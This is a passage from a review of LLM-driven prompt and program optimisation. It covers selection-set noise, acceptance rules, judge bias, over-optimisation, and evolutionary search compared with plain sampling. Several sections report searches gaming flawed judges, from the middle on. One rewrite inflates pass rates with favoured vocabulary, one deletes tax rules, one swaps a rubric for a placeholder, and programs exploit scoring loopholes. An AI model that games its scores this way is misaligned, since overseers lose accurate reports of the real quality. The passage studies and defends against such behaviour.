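A larger selection set made the scores less inflated on every task, but it produced clearly better instructions only on TREC. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points, which was smaller than its standard error. Better measurement helps only if the model produces good rewrites, and no version of the search gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

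The problem persists with a newer model and a good starting point. Hu and Tang gave Qwen3.5-4B a competent instruction from one of its own earlier searches. With 16 questions, the model appeared to gain 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the apparent gains were 6.0 on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

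Hu and Tang then ran GEPA and MIPROv2, using Qwen3.8-27B to write the prompts and Qwen3.5-4B to follow them. With 16 validation questions, GEPA appeared to gain 45.0 points on TREC but actually gained 18.5, an overstatement of more than 26 points. MIPROv2's largest overstatement was nearly 7 points, on Banking77, where the prompts it returned appeared to be 5 points better than the original but were 1.6 points worse. GEPA's published results came from held-out questions, so overstatement in the scores that guide the search doesn't affect them.

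Raising GEPA's validation set to 256 questions removed most of the overstatement but did not improve its prompts. The larger set used up the budget faster, so after 2,250 scored answers GEPA's pool held 9 prompts instead of 91. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions with either set, and the larger set raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points but required many more scored answers.

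One way to judge an apparent gain is to compare it with what luck alone would produce. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) did this for four searches with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, two using GEPA and two using SkillOpt, which edits a document of standing advice. For each search, they took the question-by-question differences between the selected text and the original, subtracted the average gain, and flipped signs at random to simulate candidates no better than the original. They simulated as many candidates as the search had tested, recorded the largest gain, and repeated this 20,000 times.

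| Search | Apparent gain | Median best gain from luck | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

GEPA and SkillOpt each had an apparent gain of 6.0 points, but only GEPA's carried over to new questions. GEPA had compared three candidates on 100 questions, and its gain was larger than luck typically produces in such a comparison. SkillOpt had compared 20 candidates on 50 questions, where luck typically produces a gain at least that large. Even a larger apparent gain can fail to carry over. With another model, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its HotpotQA selection set and lost 3.2 on new questions.

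The loss is often milder. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions, though three of the twelve that improved on validation got worse on the test. Small question sets can also hide real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each answered 16 of 24 development questions correctly but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out questions.

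The winner's curse can also mislead researchers who look through a search's discarded prompts for a better one. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found discarded prompts that seemed to beat the final choice by an average of 2.1 points on test data. When half of the test data was used to pick the best discarded prompt and the other half to measure it, the advantage became −0.1 points.

### When a search reuses its questions

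Most searches score every generation on the same selection set, so an incumbent that scored well by luck keeps its inflated score. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60% answers 12 of 16 selection questions correctly, or 75%. A better rewrite, with a true accuracy of 65%, would have to answer at least 13 correctly to replace it. If the rewrite's answers were independent of the incumbent's, this would happen only 13% of the time. Hu and Tang call this lock-in.

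Drawing new questions in every generation would expose the incumbent's luck, but it can cause a worse problem when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose that every rewrite is truly *d* points worse than the incumbent, and that the errors are independent. Greedy acceptance then replaces the incumbent whenever at least one of the *K* rewrites has an error larger than *d*. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of this is

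$$p = 1 - \Phi(d/e)^K$$

If four rewrites are each 2 points worse and the noise is the same as in the earlier 16-question example, *p* is 83%. True accuracy then falls by an average of 1.7 points per generation, even though every accepted rewrite looks like an improvement. With 256 questions, *p* is 27% and the average loss is 0.5 points per generation.

Hu and Tang compared new and reused questions in one small experiment on TREC, with 64 questions and three runs of each kind. The searches accepted 33 rewrites with new questions and 16 with reused ones, and the average real gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with reused ones. The searches with new questions also had fewer usable rewrites to choose from, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a search accepts fewer harmful changes when the incumbent's score is too high by chance.

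The main experiment gives some further support for lock-in. With 16 questions, the incumbent's inflation grew from about 8 points in the first three generations to about 14 in the last ten. Gains were overstated by an average of 9.1 points for rewrites accepted in the first generation, and by 5.2 points for rewrites that replaced an already selected incumbent. This difference is expected if the later rewrites had to beat a lucky incumbent score. Hu and Tang did not isolate lock-in as the cause, and they could not tell how many real improvements it blocks. In the runs where they scored every rewrite, 14% of the late rewrites seemed better than the incumbent by less than 1.8 points, which is within the error of the held-out measurement. Almost none of these rewrites replaced the incumbent.

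### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

A search can require stronger evidence before it replaces the incumbent, instead of using a larger selection set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) does this with a test that works like a series of bets. It runs the incumbent and the rewrite on the same questions, one at a time, and skips any question that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the rewrite each time. A question that only the rewrite gets right multiplies the stake by 1.5, and one that only the incumbent gets right halves it. PACE accepts the rewrite if the stake reaches 20.

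Seven straight wins bring the stake to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so a rewrite needs at least eight more wins than losses to reach 20. If the rewrite is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best and the expected stake never exceeds 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. This limit holds however long the test runs, so PACE can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, whereas an ordinary significance test needs the number of questions fixed in advance.

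ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection questions. One experiment planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so removing it was a known improvement. Greedy acceptance made three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help on separate questions. PACE made only one change, which was to remove the harmful instruction. With the 1.5B model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3B model, the average gain was 74 points for PACE and 54 for greedy acceptance, which did badly in some runs. PACE also used about 18% fewer questions in the 1.5B runs.

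In another experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the model chose its words partly at random. Greedy acceptance made between 13 and 21 changes per run, and at least 72% of them were useless or harmful. It lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one change per run and left accuracy almost unchanged. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence that a change helps, rather than from the betting method.

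PACE's guarantee covers one decision at a time. A search that tests 100 worthless rewrites could still accept five of them on average. As Hu and Tang point out, the guarantee also assumes new questions and a rewrite chosen in advance, so it does not apply to a search that reuses its questions or tests only the best of several rewrites.

A Bayesian rule sets the threshold according to how good rewrites usually are. If the average rewrite has a true effect of μ, and the errors are independent, the rule that maximises the expected gain from one generation accepts the best rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds

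$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

If the average rewrite lowers the score by 2 points and the other values match the earlier example, the threshold with 16 questions is 15.6 points, so a rewrite must lead by at least three questions. With 256 questions, the threshold is 1 point. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average rewrite neither raises nor lowers the score. The threshold is hard to set because μ and *s* must be estimated first, usually from a pilot run with many more questions.

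Select-then-confirm, a simpler method, picks the best rewrite on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Choosing among rewrites doesn't inflate the second score, but scores from each half are noisier than scores from the whole set.

Hu and Tang compared these approaches with greedy acceptance over complete searches, and none of the rules they tested was reliably better. With 16 questions, searches using the Bayesian rule ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy ones (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1). Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, which could be chance. A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the 1.5B model and 12.3 below with the 7B model, because it rejected nearly every rewrite, including the good early ones.

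This conflicts with the results for PACE less than it might seem to, because ZayxShawn's planted improvement was so large that 40 questions revealed it easily, whereas with 16 questions a normal improvement seldom gets the eight-win lead that PACE requires. The two studies do differ on the danger of greedy acceptance. ZayxShawn found losses in searches without real improvements, while Hu and Tang saw such losses in their early runs but not in their main experiment.

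The stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on new questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%, and more than half of the rewrites it accepted were still harmful. In a complete search with reused questions, an incumbent whose score is high by luck already blocks many rewrites, which may be why a stricter rule adds nothing.

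Hamm and Zhang (2026) prove in *TAME* that if a search accepts a change only when the measured gain is larger than the possible measurement error, and the model writing the changes never sees the test questions, then every accepted change raises the true average, with high probability. For 95% confidence in a single decision, their bound requires a margin of 17 points with 256 questions. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 18,000 questions. The bound covers the worst case, so a typical search would need fewer, but a search that follows this rule will reject most small improvements.

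Hamm and Zhang also show how losses on one topic can add up over a search. Suppose a debate search accepts a new prompt only if no topic's win rate falls more than 5 points below the incumbent's. After ten accepted changes, the win rate on one topic could be 50 points lower than at the start. Comparing each topic with the original prompt instead limits the total loss to 5 points plus measurement error. In 13 of 30 searches without such a limit, performance on some type of task fell too far at some stage while the average rose. This happened in none of the 30 searches that compared each task type with its starting level, and in none of the 30 that compared it with its best level so far.

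### Correcting the reported gain

Even if no acceptance rule improves the search, researchers can still report its results accurately. Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average, and moves less reliable estimates further. In the 16-question example, this would reduce the winner's lead from 6.1 points to 0.7. When Hu and Tang shrank the gains in their own searches this way, the average overstatement nearly disappeared, but results for individual combinations of model and task were still off by up to 8.5 points. On a reused set, the incumbent's luck affects the scores of all the rewrites together, and shrinkage can't detect it.

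*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method that uses questions kept out of the search. After fixing a shortlist of the search's best prompts, SIREN splits these questions in half at random. It uses scores on one half to set each prompt's weight and the other half to measure the weighted average performance. It averages the results over ten random splits and calculates an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the choice of prompt and the measurement.

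Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with simply reporting the shortlist's best score, on maths and law questions, with eleven models and two search methods. The best score was too high by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. In one group of 44 maths comparisons, the best score was right 21 times about whether the search had beaten the default prompt, and SIREN was right 42 times.

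These comparisons favour SIREN because its own weighting rule defined the correct answer. With the experiment's settings, prompts with accuracies of 30% and 40% would get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points may be a real difference between the best prompt and the average one. A user who plans to deploy only the best prompt needs an estimate for that prompt.

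Hu and Tang tested a more direct correction, which scores only the original instruction and the final one on questions that the search never used. With 64 questions this takes 128 answers, a tenth as many as a search with 16 selection questions uses to score its rewrites. The correction removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2, and measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred questions. If two debate prompts each win about half of their debates, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of about 9 points after 64 debates apiece.

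## Systematic error in the judge and over-optimisation

Running more debates per prompt doesn't reduce a judge's bias. If the search can produce more of the feature the judge favours, selecting harder can make the candidates worse. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls.

### Errors that slow progress and errors that reverse it

Selecting from more drafts can keep raising true quality even when the judge's scores are imperfect. Suppose that true quality and the judge's error follow independent bell curves with the same spread. By the winner's-curse formula, half of the winner's scoring lead over the mean is then real on average, and this real lead keeps growing with the number of drafts. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the winner is on average 1.1 above the mean with 10 drafts, 1.8 with 100 and 2.3 with 1,000. With a perfect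 judge, the figures would be 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2. The judge's error removes 29% of the possible gain, however many drafts there are.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when this stops being true. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They treat a score as true quality *V* plus an error *X*, keep only the outputs that score above a threshold *t*, and raise the threshold. If the error is independent of quality, extreme errors become rare as quickly as on a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the kept outputs rises without limit. The result is different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than on any exponential curve, and quality has much lighter tails:

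$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V \ge t] = E[V]$$

The average quality of the kept outputs returns to its starting level, because an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error by the judge, and such errors are unrelated to quality.

Heavy tails are probably not the usual problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and do the same job as a judge. One scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that its errors did too. A judge that marks from 1 to 10 can't make an extreme error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad family of scores, including some heavy-tailed ones, the average score under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log *N*. This rules out the worst case, in which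 the score rises without limit while the model's behaviour hardly changes, but it doesn't guarantee that quality improves.

If the judge's errors are independent of quality, selection can at worst return candidates of average quality, however extreme the errors are. The selected candidates can be worse than average only if the errors favour bad candidates. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

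### A bonus for length and confidence

Suppose a model writes three kinds of debate speech. Out of 100 drafts, 79 are ordinary and deserve 5 points, 20 are strong and deserve 7, and one is long, confident and badly argued and deserves 4. The judge marks the first two kinds correctly but adds 5 points to the third for its length and tone, giving it 9. The table shows the average results when the judge reads *N* drafts and picks the one it scores highest.

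| Drafts | Judge's score | True quality | Chance that the winner is the bad kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1% |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 4% |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 10% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 63% |
| 300 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 95% |

As the number of drafts increases, the selected speech's score keeps rising, but its true quality peaks at 12 drafts, and by 100 it is worse than a speech picked at random. In a test on ordinary drafts, this judge would be right 99% of the time, so high agreement with people on typical speeches doesn't show that a judge is safe to optimise against.

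### Measuring the amount of selection

Researchers usually plot such curves against the amount of selection instead of the number of drafts. They measure it by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each selected output, this takes the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made it, and averages the result. For best-of-N, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a bound proved by Beirami and colleagues:

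$$d \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Using natural logarithms, the bound is 0.64 for 4 drafts, 1.40 for 10 and 3.62 for 100. Selection therefore increases slowly but without limit.

The divergence *d* also limits how much selection can increase the judge's overrating. If the judge's errors lie within a range of width *M*, the average error can rise by at most *M*√(*d*/2). In the speech example *M* is 5, so the limit with 10 drafts is 4.2 points, while the actual rise is 0.4. Wahi shows that the distance from the original model doesn't determine which method is riskier. In one of his examples, a method that can move only 0.013 away can exploit the judge more than one that can move 0.28, because it moves directly towards outputs the judge overrates.

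In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the experiment that made these curves well known. They used one reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they selected outputs by an imitator's score, the original model's score first rose and then fell as *N* grew. This design makes it easy to measure "true" quality for thousands of outputs, but the measure is still a model's score.

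### Why the curve turns

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains the rise and fall in quality by ranking every possible output by the judge's score. The chance that the best of *N* outputs comes from the top 1% of this ranking is 1 − 0.99^*N*, which is 10% for 10 outputs and 63% for 100. As *N* grows, the result depends more and more on the quality of the outputs the judge scores highest. If quality improves along most of the judge's scale but drops at the top, increasing *N* raises the quality of the selected output at first and then lowers it.

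Khalaf and colleagues call over-optimisation inevitable, but their own analysis allows four outcomes as the number of drafts grows: true quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The curve of quality against number of drafts can also turn more than once, although their theorem rules this out for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose that a judge ranks answers from worst to best, and that the lowest 50% are wrong, the next 40% are right, the next 9.9% are wrong and the top 0.1% are right. Best-of-N then picks a right answer 40% of the time with one draft, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000, so the curve turns twice. It turns at most once if quality itself rises and falls only once along the judge's scale, which is a reasonable assumption for many judges.

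Soft selection is one remedy. Instead of always taking the top candidate, it draws one at random with probability proportional to

$$e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$$

If λ is zero, all candidates are equally likely to be chosen, and if λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. In the speech example, suppose there are ten drafts: one bad speech scored 9, two strong ones scored 7 and seven ordinary ones scored 5. With λ at 0.5, the bad speech is chosen 37% of the time, whereas best-of-N would always choose it.

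Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing λ or *N*. It needs a sample of outputs that have both judge scores and true scores. From these it calculates how average true quality would change with the setting, and finds the point where the rate of change is zero. If there is more than one turning point, it could pick the wrong one.

One constructed test used 60,000 responses whose scores were correct except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more drafts, well-tuned soft selection produced true quality about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. Another test used small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, as Gao and colleagues had done. Tuning kept quality at its peak where over-optimisation appeared. If the small model was wrong throughout, the best setting was no selection. HedgeTune needs the true scores only once, but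 a debate search would have to get them from people.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

A judge is least reliable on text unlike its training data, and larger samples contain more such text. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. A large prediction error on a new answer means the answer is probably unusual, so the penalty is proportional to the error.

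They tested this on up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model. The network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a school maths test. The other two tests were harder maths problems and a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best number of drafts | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
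| Reward model, 512 drafts | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty, 512 drafts | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, 512 drafts | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty recovered much of the loss, but on the two harder tests it worked better without the reward model's score, which meant just choosing the most typical answer. On those two tests, stopping at the best number of drafts also beat combining the penalty with the score, though finding that number required the correct answers.

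In one case, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also ignored the required format, which made it easy to recognise as unusual. Debate is less suited to this method, because original arguments are also unusual.

### Overrated actions in robotics

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in best-of-N selection for robot control, using simulated robots, where they could measure the true outcomes exactly. A model proposed up to 75 actions, and a simulator predicted how safe and useful each would be. The researchers then introduced errors into the predictions, such as misplaced objects or an arm that responded too strongly.

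In one group of tasks involving simulated human hands, the share of runs completed safely fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. In another task, handing over a soda can, it fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. But these cases were chosen because they showed the effect, and the soda figures come from ten runs each. Across all 60 cases, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still increased safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator.

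Khattar and colleagues kept only actions that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe, then took the most useful one. The number of chosen actions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A filter based on the same predictions can't remove these actions, because the simulator wrongly predicted that they were safe.

Soft selection raised safe completion by 1.3 to 4.4 points, depending on the type of error. With 600 runs per setting, a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance. The best λ also differed between error types.

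### Exploits that build up over generations

Best-of-N can choose only from what the original model would write, so it rarely finds an exploit that appears once in a million drafts. An evolutionary search starts each generation from earlier winners, so it can assemble such an exploit from parts. Suppose a judge adds a small bonus for each of four habits of speech, and each habit appears independently in one draft in 100. All four appear together in one draft in 100 million. A search that keeps each habit once it appears needs about 400 drafts, provided that each habit raises the score by itself and survives later rewrites.

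The logarithmic bound on best-of-N has no useful counterpart for evolved prompts. As Wahi points out, one added line can change a model's behaviour greatly while a long addition changes it little, and limiting the edits in each round doesn't limit their total over many rounds. Best-of-N curves therefore show what an evolutionary search risks, but can't be used to predict in which generation quality will start to fall.

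*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of automatic prompt rewriting in working systems for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. One rewrite adopted vocabulary that the judge scored more highly, and the share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the accuracy of the defects found did not change. In another search, a data error had marked a correct warning about missing tax clauses as wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The test sets had 9 to 100 cases and most results come from single runs, but a 57-point rise in the pass rate with no gain in accuracy is hard to attribute to chance.

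In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a model had to link words into a chain and then criticise its own links. A judge marked the chain after reading the criticism, so a model could score better by expressing no doubts. Across the tasks, the flawed score generally rose and true quality fell. These runs overstate how readily a search exploits a flawed score, because the researchers told the prompt-writing model to look for exploits. Without that instruction, it seemed less likely to suggest them.

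Exact scores for programs can also be exploited if they leave something out. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that this is a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs with language models, even after another model has checked the set-up for known loopholes. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that such exploits were more common and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited edits. This suggests limiting the size of each rewrite, though a series of small changes can still add up to an exploit.

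### Scoring the result with someone else

The direct test for over-optimisation is to evolve texts against one judge and score them with another. *StorySpark* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with story premises, which are short outlines of a story's main idea. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and scored the premises during the search. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the search, then rated 1,000 finished premises from each method.

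The evolved premises kept their lead over the strongest alternative, by 1.21 points on a 100-point scale according to the first judge and 1.24 according to the second. When the judges compared premises in pairs instead, StorySpark ranked first with DeepSeek but second with GPT-5.2.

Human raters gave StorySpark much weaker support. Four people rated 20 premises per method from 1 to 5, and StorySpark averaged 3.30 against 3.20 for MoPS, a method that combines story elements without evolving them. StorySpark scored higher on originality but lower on how fascinating the premises were. The human test also left out the strongest automatic competitor, so it can't confirm the lead the two models gave StorySpark.

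*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) rescored outputs from ten of its own prompts and ten from SPO, the rival method in the DEEVO experiments. Its own prompts led by 0.18 points with the Llama 3.3 judge used in the search, and they stayed ahead with judges from other model families. The difference between the methods is therefore probably not due to one judge's bias. The comparison doesn't show how much of either method's improvement over its starting prompts was real.

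Changing the judge's instructions can sometimes expose inflated scores. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded responses from a model trained by reinforcement learning, telling the judge not to reward responses merely for claiming to be correct. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Training can change a model more than prompt evolution does, so the fall may not be as large for evolved prompts, but an evolved debate prompt could encourage the same kind of claim.

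### How well the defences work

A panel of judges helps when its members make different mistakes. In the speech example, suppose the panel averages three scores. If only one judge gives the five-point bonus, the bad speech averages 5.7 and loses to a strong speech with 7. If two judges give it, the bad speech averages 7.3 and wins. Using the lowest of the three scores would make the bad speech lose in both cases, but would fail if all three judges shared the bias. They could easily share a bias towards length, since every judge in Zarei and colleagues' summary experiment preferred longer texts.

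Wahi makes the same point about shared preferences but doesn't measure how much panels help in prompt searches. Eisenstein and colleagues found that panels of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Repeated selection against a panel can also find mistakes that its members share.

A second judge kept out of the search avoids this, because selection never acts on its mistakes. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model against a small Qwen judge and found that the model produced overlong and repetitive replies. All the exploits worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a stronger model not used in training. A second judge still can't detect errors it shares with the first, and like a held-out set, it loses its value if researchers adjust the search to suit it.

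In the same experiment, adding a length term to the score led to other exploits. A length limit likewise removes one way to win the judge's favour, and selection then favours the next easiest. A limit is still worth having for debate speeches, which have time limits anyway.

Improving the judge's instructions may achieve little. Wahi tried four revisions of a code-quality rubric, and the judge's agreement with reference ratings never rose above its starting level of 46.3%. With the same rubric, making the judge explain its reasons before giving a score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain was five projects out of 54, and a model had supplied most of the reference ratings.

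Early stopping can prevent large losses. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, using the best number of drafts instead of 512 would have avoided losses of 3.0 to 15.6 points, though the unfamiliarity penalty alone gained more on every test. The judge's score can't be used to decide when to stop, because it usually continues to rise after quality has peaked. Without true scores, the only option is to select less aggressively from the start. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests aiming for roughly a chosen top fraction of the scores instead of the maximum. Held-out cases don't show when to stop either, if the same judge scores them. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the search cases and 10.5 on held-out ones, which is good evidence against memorisation but not against a bias in the judge that scored both.

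Human checks can catch errors that no automatic score reveals. In one of Wahi's early searches, a rewrite replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program filled in the missing ratings with 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the experts' average than the judge's real ratings were. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the search promoted the broken prompt. The problem was found only through a human audit.

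Reading an evolved prompt is often quicker than reading its outputs. When Biddulph and Carroll had a model delete the instructions that described an exploit, true quality rose and the flawed score fell. But they had told the model which exploit to remove, and a few prompts produced the exploit without openly describing it, so someone should read outputs too. In the speech example, reading five winners would reveal at least one bad speech 99% of the time with 100 drafts, but only 18% with four. Occasional checks are therefore much more likely to catch an exploit once it is common among the winners than when it has just appeared.

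## Evolution compared with drawing more samples

The best results of evolutionary search with language models come from problems whose solutions can be checked exactly, and an exact check leaves far less room for exploits than a judge does. These results don't by themselves show that evolution helped, because the same money would have paid for many more independent attempts, which might have worked as well.

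### Discoveries with an exact check

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system best known for a result about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three in a line, on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found one with 512 points, larger than any known before.

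People had written most of the program that builds the set, and the language model evolved only the short function that assigns each point a priority. The program repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that breaks no rule. The experiments used about a million samples, and 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points. At that rate, a researcher would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of success. On a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one evolved program and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

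Other problems were easier, such as online bin packing, in which a program must place each item in a bin as it arrives and use as few bins as possible. Every run of FunSearch beat the standard rules. On the largest standard test set, a rule evolved on small cases used 2.5% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the best standard rule used 4.9% more.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite a whole file of code and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting before.

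*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. The candidates were usually search programs, each given a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. One compute-heavy model call could start a numerical search through millions of possibilities that needed little compute, so ordinary computation did part of the searching.

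Preparing a problem took up to a few hours, but the preparation mattered a great deal. One problem asks for the smallest set of points with a certain property in a grid of *q*² points. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out a number of points proportional to *q* log *q*. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^1.5 was possible, without saying how, and it found ways to do so. For *q* near 10,000, ignoring constant factors, this means leaving out a million points instead of about 92,000. AlphaEvolve also did better when its users were experts in the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* recounts that, on harder scientific questions, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

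Such discoveries can now cost little. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to fill grids with as many ones as possible so that no three rows and three columns cross only at ones. It settled three cases exactly, including a maximum of 116 ones in an 11×21 grid, and found lower bounds for 41 others, at $15 to $30 per grid. Here too, people shaped the search, by describing the problem as a grid because models handle graphs poorly, and by giving partial credit for a second grid that broke few rules. The search reached the maximum in only four of seven cases where it was already known, so some of the 41 new bounds can probably be improved.

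### Two simple baselines

When an evolutionary system finds a result, plain sampling might have found it too. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using two methods that never choose parents by their scores.

Independent sampling is best-of-N. For the mathematical problems, the model wrote 2,000 programs from scratch and the researchers kept the best. Sequential sampling starts with 20 programs. For each of the next 20, the prompt includes three programs and their scores, with the programs chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran without errors. After ten batches, the process starts over. The model can learn from earlier attempts, but a high-scoring program is no more likely to appear in its prompt than a low-scoring one.

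The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) developed with the company Sakana AI. It favours high-scoring programs as parents, rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones and switches between language models. Gideoni and colleagues gave every method $20 for model calls on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, enough for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. All methods used models from the Gemini 2.5 family and the same prompts, which contained few hints.

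| Method | Better than ShinkaEvolve | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. But ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five, so the result doesn't show that evolution is useless.

The counts are also uncertain because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. Testing all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. A single run can easily miss a result that the system can find. In a separate test of packing 26 circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with the sparse prompt. The nine problems are good evidence against a large advantage for ShinkaEvolve at this budget, but only weak evidence about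 which method is best.

The expert hints made both sampling methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints corrected mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve. If each system uses its own prompt, a comparison may therefore measure the prompts instead of the search.

Every $20 search did badly on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve had raised the known lower bound from 592 to 593, while ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both sampling methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap can't be credited to evolution alone.

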